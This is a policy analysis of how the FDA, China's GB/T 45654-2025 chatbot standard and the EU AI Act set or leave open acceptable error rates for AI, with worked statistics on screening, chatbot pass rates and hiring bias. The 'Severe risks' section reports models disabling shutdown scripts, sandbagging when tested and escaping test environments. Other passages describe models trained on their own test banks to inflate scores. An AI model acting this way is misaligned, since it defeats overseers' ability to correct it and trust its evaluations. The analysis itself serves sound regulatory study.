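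IDx-DR's trial included 198 patients with the disease. Correctly identifying about 161 of them, or 81 per cent, would have been enough to rule out a sensitivity of 75 per cent. IDx-DR would have failed if the lower end of its confidence interval had needed to exceed 85 per cent. To pass that test with the same sensitivity, the company would have needed about 730 patients with the disease, in a trial of roughly 3,000 people.

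The published justification for the goals is thin. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in *IDx-DR* by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software authorised, attributes them to "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". That doesn't explain why the FDA accepted 85 per cent rather than 80. The FDA gave fuller reasons for accepting the remaining errors. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a missed case, and people with diabetes should see an eye specialist every year anyway. A false alarm therefore only sends patients to an appointment they should already have.

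The weakness in this reasoning is that, according to Abràmoff and colleagues, fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. Many patients whose disease the device misses won't see a specialist that year, and a negative result may make them even less likely to go. But low attendance is also the best argument for the device, because a test that finds 87 per cent of cases is a great improvement for someone who would otherwise have no examination. Ophthalmologists also miss cases. In three earlier studies, they found 33, 34 and 73 per cent by examining patients' eyes directly.

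A single sensitivity score also gives every missed case the same weight, however severe the disease. IDx-DR detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so most of the cases it missed were milder. A regulator could set a higher minimum sensitivity for severe disease, but the trial would need more severe cases to check whether a device met it. With only 38, the confidence interval ran from 86 to almost 100 per cent.

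The scores also leave out 33 people whose photographs the software could not use, ten of whom had the disease. If these ten counted as missed cases, the sensitivity would be 83 per cent, below the goal. The FDA instructs clinics to retest such patients or refer them to a specialist. If all 33 instead counted as referrals, the sensitivity would be 88 per cent, but the specificity would fall to 86 per cent. A rule that sets minimum scores must therefore specify how to count unusable images.

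### The same scores at two disease rates

The positive predictive value is the likelihood that a patient with a positive result has the disease. It was 73 per cent in the trial, but it depends heavily on how common the disease is. The researchers had recruited extra people with high blood sugar to get enough cases. About 19 per cent of the 500 people recruited without this selection had the disease.

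The table applies the trial's rounded results, 87 and 91 per cent, to 10,000 patients in a clinic with a disease rate similar to the trial's and in one where the disease is much rarer. It also shows a device that performs exactly at the levels the trial had to rule out, 75 and 77.5 per cent.

| Device | Patients with the disease | Missed cases | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
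| Trial results | 2,000 (20%) | 260 | 720 | 71% |
| Trial results | 500 (5%) | 65 | 855 | 34% |
| Levels to rule out | 2,000 (20%) | 500 | 1,800 | 45% |
| Levels to rule out | 500 (5%) | 125 | 2,138 | 15% |

Where the disease is rare, the same software misses fewer people, but two-thirds of its positive results are wrong. A clinic with few eye specialists nearby might find 855 unnecessary referrals a serious burden, so a regulator that sets minimum scores should specify which patients they are meant for.

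### Rules for later devices

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it also created a legal category for similar products, the "retinal diagnostic software device". US federal regulations (eCFR) place these moderate-risk devices in Class II and subject them to "special controls". The manufacturer must measure sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under realistic conditions and publish them with confidence intervals, but the controls set no minimum score. It must also test how results vary between users and cameras, train the users, and have a protocol for judging which later changes could affect safety.

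Goals can therefore differ between devices that do the same job. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists goals of 82 per cent sensitivity and 87 per cent specificity for a competitor to IDx-DR that the FDA cleared in 2022. If 500 of 10,000 patients had the disease, a device that exactly met those goals would miss 90 cases and raise about 1,240 false alarms. A device that exactly met IDx-DR's goals would miss 75 and raise about 1,660. Either balance is defensible, but the FDA could make the choice clearer by publishing its reasons for each device.

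Later devices usually reach the market through a 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive, and published counts of earlier authorisations show that more than 90 per cent were 510(k) clearances. Comparison saves companies from repeating expensive trials for small changes. In 2022 the FDA cleared version 2.3 of IDx-DR by comparing it with version 2.0. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* shows that the evidence reused data from the 2018 trial and gave almost the same scores, about 88 and 90 per cent.

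Old test images can show that an update hasn't made the software worse on those patients, but not how it performs on new ones. Developers who see the results repeatedly may also adjust their software to suit the images. Standards can fall over a long chain of comparisons, as Ziosi and colleagues warned about successive AI models.

### New hospitals and different patients

Scores from one setting often don't hold in another. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory set of images, ten percentage points higher than in the clinical trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to less skilled photographers and less strict selection of patients. The trial also used a better reference method, which revealed disease that the experts in the laboratory study could not have seen, so some of the apparent drop was due to an error in the earlier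 score.

Larger losses of accuracy have occurred elsewhere. In 2021 Aaron Lee and colleagues tested seven retinal screening systems on images from nearly 24,000 American veterans in Seattle and Atlanta, and found sensitivities from 51 to 86 per cent. That year, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used program from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed it.

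Accuracy can also vary within a single trial. Innolitics reports that the specificity of EyeArt, another retinal device, ranged from 85.2 to 92.0 per cent across groups of participants. The false-alarm rate was therefore nearly twice as high in one group as in another.

The IDx-DR trial found no significant difference in sensitivity by age, sex, race, ethnicity or site. This is reassuring but weak evidence that the system works equally well across groups, because the subgroups were small. If Black participants had the disease at the average rate, about 56 of them had it. With so few cases, the trial would probably not have detected a difference between 80 per cent sensitivity in that group and 90 per cent in everyone else.

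About 13 per cent of Black participants who completed the trial had no analysable result, compared with 6 per cent of white participants. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant difference by race overall, and more than half of the missing results were due to the experts' grading rather than the software. Still, a regulator could require companies to report unusable results for each group, because a device can be equally accurate for everyone it assesses but fail more often to assess people in some groups.

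Stronger evidence of unequal performance comes from chest X-rays. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues showed in 2021 that AI models trained on large public image collections wrongly classed sick patients as healthy more often if the patients were women, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. An average score can hide such differences, so a minimum score for each large subgroup would protect patients better, though it would require a bigger trial.

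Hospitals can detect some of these problems if they keep checking a device after they buy it. In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products continue to work well, but "that's not always happening".

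### Generative AI

Sensitivity and specificity can measure the accuracy of software that gives a limited set of answers, even if a very general model produces them. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, September 2026) reported a 510(k) clearance for software built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The software marks suspected abnormalities on X-rays, so experts can check each mark.

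A written report is harder to score because two reports with different wording can both be right, and a single report can be partly wrong. It might mention a tumour but place it in the wrong lung, or describe every finding correctly but give the wrong treatment recommendation. The FDA has given breakthrough status to software that drafts radiology reports, as most recently reported in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), but this status only speeds up review and doesn't permit sale.

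The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. Yet in December 2025 the FDA had cleared UpDoc, an insulin app that its maker calls the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models", according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. The department presumably doesn't count UpDoc because the language model only handles the conversation. A doctor sets the treatment plan, and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

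The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc compares the app with an older insulin product and marks clinical studies as "not applicable". The company submitted software documentation and tests of whether people could use the app safely. Keeping the language model out of the dose calculation removes much of the danger, but the model could still record a spoken blood sugar reading of 70 as 170, and the algorithm would then calculate the dose from the wrong number. The published summary contains no error rate for that step.

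In August 2026 the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy, asked for views on how to evaluate these devices. The paper rates a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives examples ranging from suggesting a cream for poison ivy, which is low risk, to starting stroke treatment without a doctor. Riskier devices would need more evidence, but the FDA hasn't specified how much for each level of risk, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

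The FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify, rather than a single score. A device would take standard tests of up to ten abilities, including recognising emergencies, calculating doses, expressing uncertainty and serving different groups of patients equally well. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for instance by running the device in a hospital without showing its answers to staff. A device can still miss a case, as when a chatbot reassures someone having a heart attack, or raise false alarms. Innolitics notes that the FDA would also treat sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm.

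The required level of accuracy is still undecided. Digital Health Insights quotes the FDA's suggestion that a device might have to match a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". These standards can differ widely. A retinal test with a sensitivity of 50 per cent would have detected a larger share of cases than the ophthalmologists did in two of the three studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, but it would miss half the cases that an expert panel found. The panel is the better standard where patients could otherwise see a good specialist, while the median clinician is more reasonable where the alternative is ordinary care.

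The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Innolitics, which advises companies that would save money from the exchange, strongly supports it, arguing that a trial measures one version of a product at one moment, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. A pilot programme called TEMPO already exempts some digital health products, including an AI voice agent that provides therapy by phone, from authorisation before sale while their makers collect data.

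Monitoring works well for errors that soon come to light, such as an impossible dose, but badly for missed disease. Specialists examine the patients whom a screening test flags and discover the false alarms, but usually nobody re-examines those with negative results. In the clinic with a 5 per cent disease rate, a full examination of 1,000 patients with negative results would find about seven missed cases. If the test's sensitivity fell from 87 to 77 per cent, the same check would find about 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

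## Pass rates for generative AI in China

China has had pass rates for chatbots of all kinds since 2024, whereas the FDA has not yet decided how accurate a medical chatbot must be. In the Chinese test, an assessor asks the model questions and marks each answer as acceptable or unacceptable against a list of 31 risks. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

### The law and the standard behind it

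The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) do not themselves contain pass rates. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The requirement therefore depends on a service's possible influence on the public, not on the size of its model, and even a huge model is exempt if a laboratory keeps it to itself. If a company breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, the authorities can suspend its service.

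The numbers came from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) told companies to assess their own compliance or hire an outside assessor, and to submit the report when they filed. If a company did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal review had to sign the report. A company that missed a figure could argue that another measure had the same effect, or describe how it planned to comply, and the report's conclusion would then be that it "partially" met the requirements. TC260-003 didn't specify what the authorities should do with such a report.

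In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation issued GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on this document. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect that November. It keeps the main figures but gives them different status. The main text contains the 90 per cent pass rate for answers and a 5 per cent limit on harmful material in training sources. The other pass rates and the sample sizes are in an appendix marked "for reference". The "T" in the standard's code stands for *tuijian*, or "recommended", meaning that the standard as a whole is voluntary.

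In practice a company can't easily ignore the standard. The law requires the assessment and filing, and the standard's introduction describes it as support for filing, testing and evaluation. A company that missed the figures would have to convince the regulator another way that its service was safe. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). Another 955 apps that use a filed model had registered with local offices. Apps must display the name and number of the model they use. Foreign companies file too. Yicai's *133 More Generative AI Services Complete Filing* (2026) links to a report that Apple had completed the filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops.

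These counts don't show how many services the authorities rejected or what the others scored. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### The tests in order

The 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights or health, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive services such as medical information.

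Testing begins with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a term that covers the first four groups of risks, the company may not collect from that source. It checks again after collection and then filters everything that remains. Under the appendix, people then inspect at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, and at least 96 per cent must pass. Software inspects at least a tenth of all the data, of which at least 98 per cent must pass. The threshold for software is probably higher because keyword searches and classifiers overlook problems that people notice.

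To test the model's answers, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. People mark the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software marks the answers to at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. This requirement applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering. If 10 per cent of the answers were unacceptable and a filter blocked nine out of ten of those, users would see unacceptable answers to 1 per cent of such questions. The standard sets no pass rate for the finished service, so a company doesn't have to show that its filter works this well.

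The last tests use two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and at most 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones. The permitted questions cover sensitive subjects, including China's political system, its history, ethnicity and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every question about politics.

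### What the samples can show

Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 89 per cent of all the questions that the bank is meant to represent. In a random sample of 1,000, the expected number of acceptable answers is 890, and the standard deviation, the typical size of the chance variation, is

√(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11) ≈ 9.9

The pass mark of 900 is only about one standard deviation higher, so the model passes about one time in six. A model with a true rate of 91 per cent fails about one time in eight. The other tests have different sample sizes, which makes some of them much more reliable than others:

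| Test marked by people | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Chance of passing if the true rate is one percentage point too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable | Less than 1 in 500 |
| Answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | About 1 in 6 |
| Forbidden questions | 300 questions | 95% refused | More than 1 in 4 |

The most precise of these tests is the one on training data, although users only ever see the answers.

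Repeating a test also improves a weak model's chances of passing. If the company in the example tried four fresh samples of 1,000 questions, it would have a slightly better than even chance of reaching 900 at least once. The standard doesn't limit the number of attempts. Having software mark a second sample makes a lucky pass less likely, but only if the software is about as strict as the human markers.

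A regulator could reduce these errors by requiring a margin, as the FDA did for IDx-DR. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is above 90 per cent, a model would need about 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000. The Chinese standard instead compares the score directly with the pass mark.

### Who chooses the questions

All these calculations assume that the questions are a fair sample of what users might ask, but the company writes the question bank itself. The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each risk but no level of difficulty, so a company could fill the bank with crude requests that almost any model refuses. A larger sample from such a bank would only measure the model's performance on easy questions more precisely.

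A company can also train its model on the test. The standard recommends building a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, using it to improve the model, and then testing again. That is sensible engineering, but nothing in the standard requires the company to keep those questions out of the bank it uses for the final score. Suppose a model handles 80 per cent of unfamiliar questions acceptably. If the company has trained it on 60 per cent of the bank, and it now gets 99 per cent of those questions right, its expected score is

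0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 80 = 91.4 per cent

and it will usually pass. The appendix advises companies to update the bank at least once a month, which helps only if the new questions differ from those in the training data.

Levy and Perl cite research by Stanovsky and colleagues in which minor changes of wording made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5 to 20 per cent of cases. A model that refuses exactly 285 of 300 forbidden questions just passes. If rewording reversed its response to one question in ten, it would refuse about 258, or 86 per cent, and clearly fail.

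The obvious remedy is for someone else to test models with secret questions. In China National Radio's *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' self-assessment with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Spot checks with unfamiliar questions would reveal a model that had only learned the question bank. But in the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's technical centre, said that China urgently needed to fill gaps in routine professional testing, including tests of safety guardrails.

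### Very different harms under one score

The 90 per cent pass rate counts all unacceptable answers equally, so a rude generalisation about people from one province lowers a model's score as much as advice that could kill someone. The weight given to each kind of harm therefore depends on how many questions the bank contains about it, and the appendix sets different minimums. The last column of this table assumes a bank of 2,000 questions that includes only the minimum number for the group listed.

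| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions | Expected score of a model that fails only these questions, and fails them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | 80% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 77.5% |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | 95% |
| Harm to others' rights or health | 7 | 140 | 93% |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | 98% |

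A model could give an unacceptable answer to every question about privacy, defamation and danger to people's health and still pass with a score of 93 per cent, but it would fail if it did the same with the first two groups of risks. Danger to someone's physical or mental health is a single risk with a minimum of 20 questions, or 1 per cent of the bank. The refusal tests need not cover it, because they only have to cover the first two groups.

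The first group includes promoting terrorism and violence, which most governments would want a chatbot to avoid, but also inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. A truthful answer that embarrassed the government could count as a failure. A company might raise its score by making its model more evasive about politics, which would not make anyone physically safer. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in the sense that applies to cars or medical devices.

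A separate pass mark for each group would fix part of this. A regulator could tolerate some failures on copyright and almost none on suicide or poisons. But it would need far more than 20 questions about each severe harm, because a random half of the bank would contain only about ten of those 20.

### Severe risks

TC260-003 also told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. Its tests didn't measure these dangers, and it set no limits for them. The 2025 standard leaves the passage out.

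These dangers now appear in a separate series of documents from the same committee. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the September 2025 version introduced principles for grading risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap", according to China Daily.

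TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes such behaviour in more detail, referring to reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It warns that AI agents may begin cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task, and that AI is starting to accelerate its own development.

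Under the framework's principle on grading, regulators and companies should consider where a system operates, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. The principle sets no figures for these factors, though an appendix covers grading. The framework can't by itself keep a system off the market, whatever its grade. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in Hangzhou Net's *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026) that it is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick. It could still prove important, since the pass rates for chatbots also began in a committee's technical document and reached a national standard 14 months later.

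A pass rate would suit these risks badly, though. If a model refused 90 per cent of requests for help with a biological weapon, a patient user could ask again in different words. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score would be weak evidence of how it behaves afterwards. Capability thresholds would avoid the first problem because they don't depend on how often a model refuses.

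### Is this a measure of acceptable risk?

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets a measurable criterion for AI safety. It defines what counts as a failure, how many questions to sample and how many failures to allow. Levy and Perl claimed in April 2026, when the standard had been in force for five months, that no major framework states acceptable risk in measurable terms. This is true of the Interim Measures, which their account of China covers, but they mention neither GB/T 45654-2025 nor TC260-003.

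Their claim is stronger if "risk" means the probability and severity of harm. The pass rate is a performance criterion, and estimating harm from it would also require knowing how often people ask such questions, which the standard doesn't specify. Suppose a service answers 100 million questions a day and one in 1,000 resembles those in the test bank. At a 10 per cent failure rate, it would give 10,000 unacceptable answers a day before filtering. A second service with the same traffic and failure rate would give 100 if only one in 100,000 of its questions resembled those in the test bank. Both services would have the same score, and the score would not show whether the unacceptable answers were insults or instructions for making poison.

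## Acceptable risk without a number in EU rules for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act requires the remaining risk from high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be acceptable, but gives no figure for how much is acceptable. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, whereas China's standard sets a pass mark without estimating harm. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

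### What Articles 9 and 15 leave open

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the Act's wording as of July 2026. Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them in the order that ISO/IEC recommend, starting by improving the design as far as is technically feasible.

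The risk that remains must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The wording doesn't specify who makes this judgement, but the provider has to make it because the provider has the duty to comply. A national authority can later ask the provider to demonstrate compliance.

Article 15 also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, cybersecurity and robustness (the ability to cope with errors and faults). The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum. Article 10, on data, sets no minimum either.

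| Article | Wording | What the provider has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | How much harm may remain |
| 9 | Reduction as far as "technically feasible" | When to stop improving the design |
| 9 | Tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" | What to measure and which score is a pass |
| 10 | Data that are "sufficiently representative" | How closely the data must match the people affected |
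| 15 | "Appropriate level of accuracy" | The minimum accuracy |
| 15 | "As resilient as possible" | Which faults the system must withstand |

The EU AI Act requires numerical limits, in the form of "probabilistic thresholds", but each provider sets its own. The provider must set them before testing, and they only have to suit the system's intended purpose, which the provider also defines.

Article 8 restricts this freedom somewhat by requiring providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. That makes it hard to defend an error rate that competitors improved on years ago, but because the standard is relative, it requires little if all hiring software is poor.

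Another clause limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. Read literally, the clause exempts severe risks from the acceptability test if nobody knows how to reduce them, although the test matters most for such risks. A court might well reject that reading.

### What the standards contain

Legislators expected harmonised standards to turn these phrases into something engineers could apply. The Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. A system that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with whichever requirements of Articles 9 to 15 the standard covers, according to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*. Before a standard can have this effect, the Commission reviews it against the Act, as its *General FAQ* explains.

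By late November 2026 one standard, EN 18286, had become a harmonised standard. It covers quality management, meaning the written procedures, responsibilities and records that Article 17 requires. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and it gained harmonised status on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard governs how a company organises its work, not how well its product must perform, so CEN-CENELEC's claim that it "changes everything" is too strong.

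Acceptable risk falls under prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptability but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider's management adopts a policy for choosing the criteria. The provider then sets criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk, and keeps the results in a file. The public enquiry in Germany ran until 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body.

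Medical device makers have also set their own acceptable level of risk for years, as their risk standard, ISO 14971, leaves that decision to them. But in the EU, an outside body examines all but the lowest-risk medical devices before sale. Among the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, only biometric systems currently undergo such an examination, so the provider of a hiring program both sets the criteria for acceptable risk and assesses whether it has met them.

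The standard on accuracy is further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a combined document on accuracy and robustness, with a draft due in January 2027. The committee then began a separate project on accuracy, prEN 18229-4, on 4 August 2026, according to another DIN listing. The accuracy requirement was originally due to apply to hiring software two days earlier. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the document will contain concepts, requirements and guidance and won't be specific to any sector. A document that covers every sector seems unlikely to set a useful minimum score.

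DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* lists a draft of prEN 18283 for November 2026. The draft's scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" of the system. For a hiring system, this gives the seller and the employer a say in what counts as unwanted bias, although applicants bear the risk.

| Subject | Document | Status in late November 2026 | Numerical limit |
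|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Harmonised since 14 October | No, it covers company procedures |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, German enquiry closed | No, the provider sets the criteria |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Separate project since August | None in the published scope |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft listed for November | None in the published scope |

### A law that waited for its standards

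The duties for listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. On 8 July 2026, the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the legislators' reasons, attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

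Legally, the Act never depended on the standards, because following them is voluntary. But its wording is so open that thousands of companies and 27 countries would each have had to work out what "acceptable" and "appropriate" meant, and the legislators decided that this would cost too much. In effect, the timetable of two private bodies helped determine when job applicants would get the law's protection. Participants who disliked the rules also had a reason to work slowly, whether or not any did.

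The delay won't produce a limit on risk either. Legislators waited partly for a risk management standard that lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable. The standard will still provide a useful common method, because an authority can check whether a company set its criteria in advance and compare different companies' files.

To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a standard could skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "exceptional and temporary" and explains that comments from the enquiry would go into the next version. The drawback is that if a trade union found a flaw in a test for bias, companies could rely on the flawed version until the committee replaced it.

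A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that private institutions were writing far-reaching rules without enough openness. In its decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration, partly because the Commission reviews the substance of each standard, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Price is one obstacle to transparency, as DIN charges at least €173.40 for a copy of the draft standard on risk management.

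The postponement also widens an exemption for older products. Under the transitional rules, a provider that lawfully sold a system before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. A company could launch its hiring program in November 2027 and sell that version for years. It would have a reason not to redesign the program, even if doing so would make it fairer.

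Lawmakers who rely on standards need a substitute that takes effect when the standards are late. In principle, the AI Act provides one by letting the Commission write "common specifications" itself, but the recitals list these among the things that were not ready.

### What the provider of a hiring program has to decide

A hypothetical program ranks applications for customer-service jobs, and the employer's recruiters read only the top quarter. The provider first records this purpose, which affects whether the program's risks are acceptable. The same program might be acceptable for ordering applications but unacceptable for rejecting people automatically. Automatic rejection is also a foreseeable misuse, so the provider has to assess it even if the contract forbids it.

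The next step is to identify the hazards. The program may overlook a qualified person. It may mark down gaps in employment, which would affect more women than men. Recruiters may also trust the ranking too much, which providers must guard against under Article 14.

To estimate these risks, the provider needs to know who was qualified. Suppose experts grade 2,000 past applications, half from men and half from women, and consider 300 of the men and 200 of the women qualified. Article 10 requires the provider to record its assumptions about what such data measure, and the main one here is that the experts judged fairly. If they also marked applicants down for career breaks, there were more than 200 qualified women, and the test will miss the bias it is meant to find.

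The provider sets its thresholds before testing. It might require the program to put at least 75 per cent of the qualified applicants in the top quarter, and allow this share to differ between men and women by at most 5 percentage points. Neither figure comes from the Act. A rival could choose 60 per cent and 30 points, and only an authority or a court could reject those thresholds as inappropriate.

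In the test, the program shortlists 240 of the 300 qualified men and 160 of the 200 qualified women, which is 80 per cent of each. It meets both thresholds. But with samples of this size, the true gap could plausibly be as large as about 7 points in either direction, even though the measured gap is zero. The provider must therefore decide whether its 5-point limit applies to the measured gap or to the whole range of plausible values. If it applies to the whole range, the program fails and the provider needs a larger test.

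The program has still missed 100 qualified people. The provider could retrain it and then add a control, such as showing recruiters a random 5 per cent of the 1,500 applications below the line. Those 75 applications would include about five of the 100 people. This is a weak remedy, but it would help the employer notice if the program got worse.

Finally, the provider has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At the same rate, a million applications would include 50,000 qualified people whom the program had left off the shortlist. The provider might argue that tired recruiters overlook more, but it would need evidence of that. It records its reasons and declares the program's accuracy in the instructions. It must also give the program's performance for particular groups "when appropriate", which is probably always the case for hiring software.

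Checking for ethnic bias is harder than checking for sex bias, because EU law treats ethnicity as sensitive data. The Act lets a provider process this data to detect and correct bias, but only if using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

### The four-fifths comparison

Guidelines adopted by four US federal agencies in 1978 contain the kind of figure that the AI Act lacks. They compare the rates at which an employer selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If one group's rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that an apparently neutral procedure puts the group at a disadvantage. The employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related and necessary. The agencies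 therefore use the ratio to identify procedures that need justification, not as a limit on lawful discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on adverse impact.

The comparison can be misleading. The table shows it for the program above and for a competing program that shortlists equal numbers of men and women from the same 2,000 applicants.

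| | First program | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Men shortlisted, of 1,000 | 300 | 250 |
| Women shortlisted, of 1,000 | 200 | 250 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Qualified men found, of 300 | 240 (80%) | 225 (75%) |
| Qualified women found, of 200 | 160 (80%) | 100 (50%) |

The competitor has a perfect ratio but overlooks half of the qualified women. The first program falls below four-fifths although it finds the same share of qualified people in both groups. But the ratio doesn't require anyone to decide who is qualified, so it can expose a bias that the experts share with the program. A provider would learn more from both measures than from either one alone.

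The ratio also works badly for a first filter that lets most people through. If 98 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women pass, the ratio is 0.82, just above four-fifths, even though the filter rejects women at ten times the rate of men.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit and publish the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though it would still be subject to ordinary discrimination law.

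Applicants and journalists can use such figures only if employers publish them. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found audit reports from 18. The law applies only where a tool replaces or substantially assists human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the other 373 were breaking the law. The AI Act has a similar weakness, because a provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk. But the provider must document and register that conclusion, which gives authorities a record to check.

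### Whether a right can have an acceptable failure rate

Companies that judge their own products have a conflict of interest, and the reasoning used to accept safety risks is hard to apply to rights. HSE can tolerate a small chance of death for each worker because the risk is spread over many people, most of whom gain something from the activity. A woman whom a program ranks lower because of her sex gains nothing from its accuracy for other applicants, and EU law gives her a claim however rarely the program does this.

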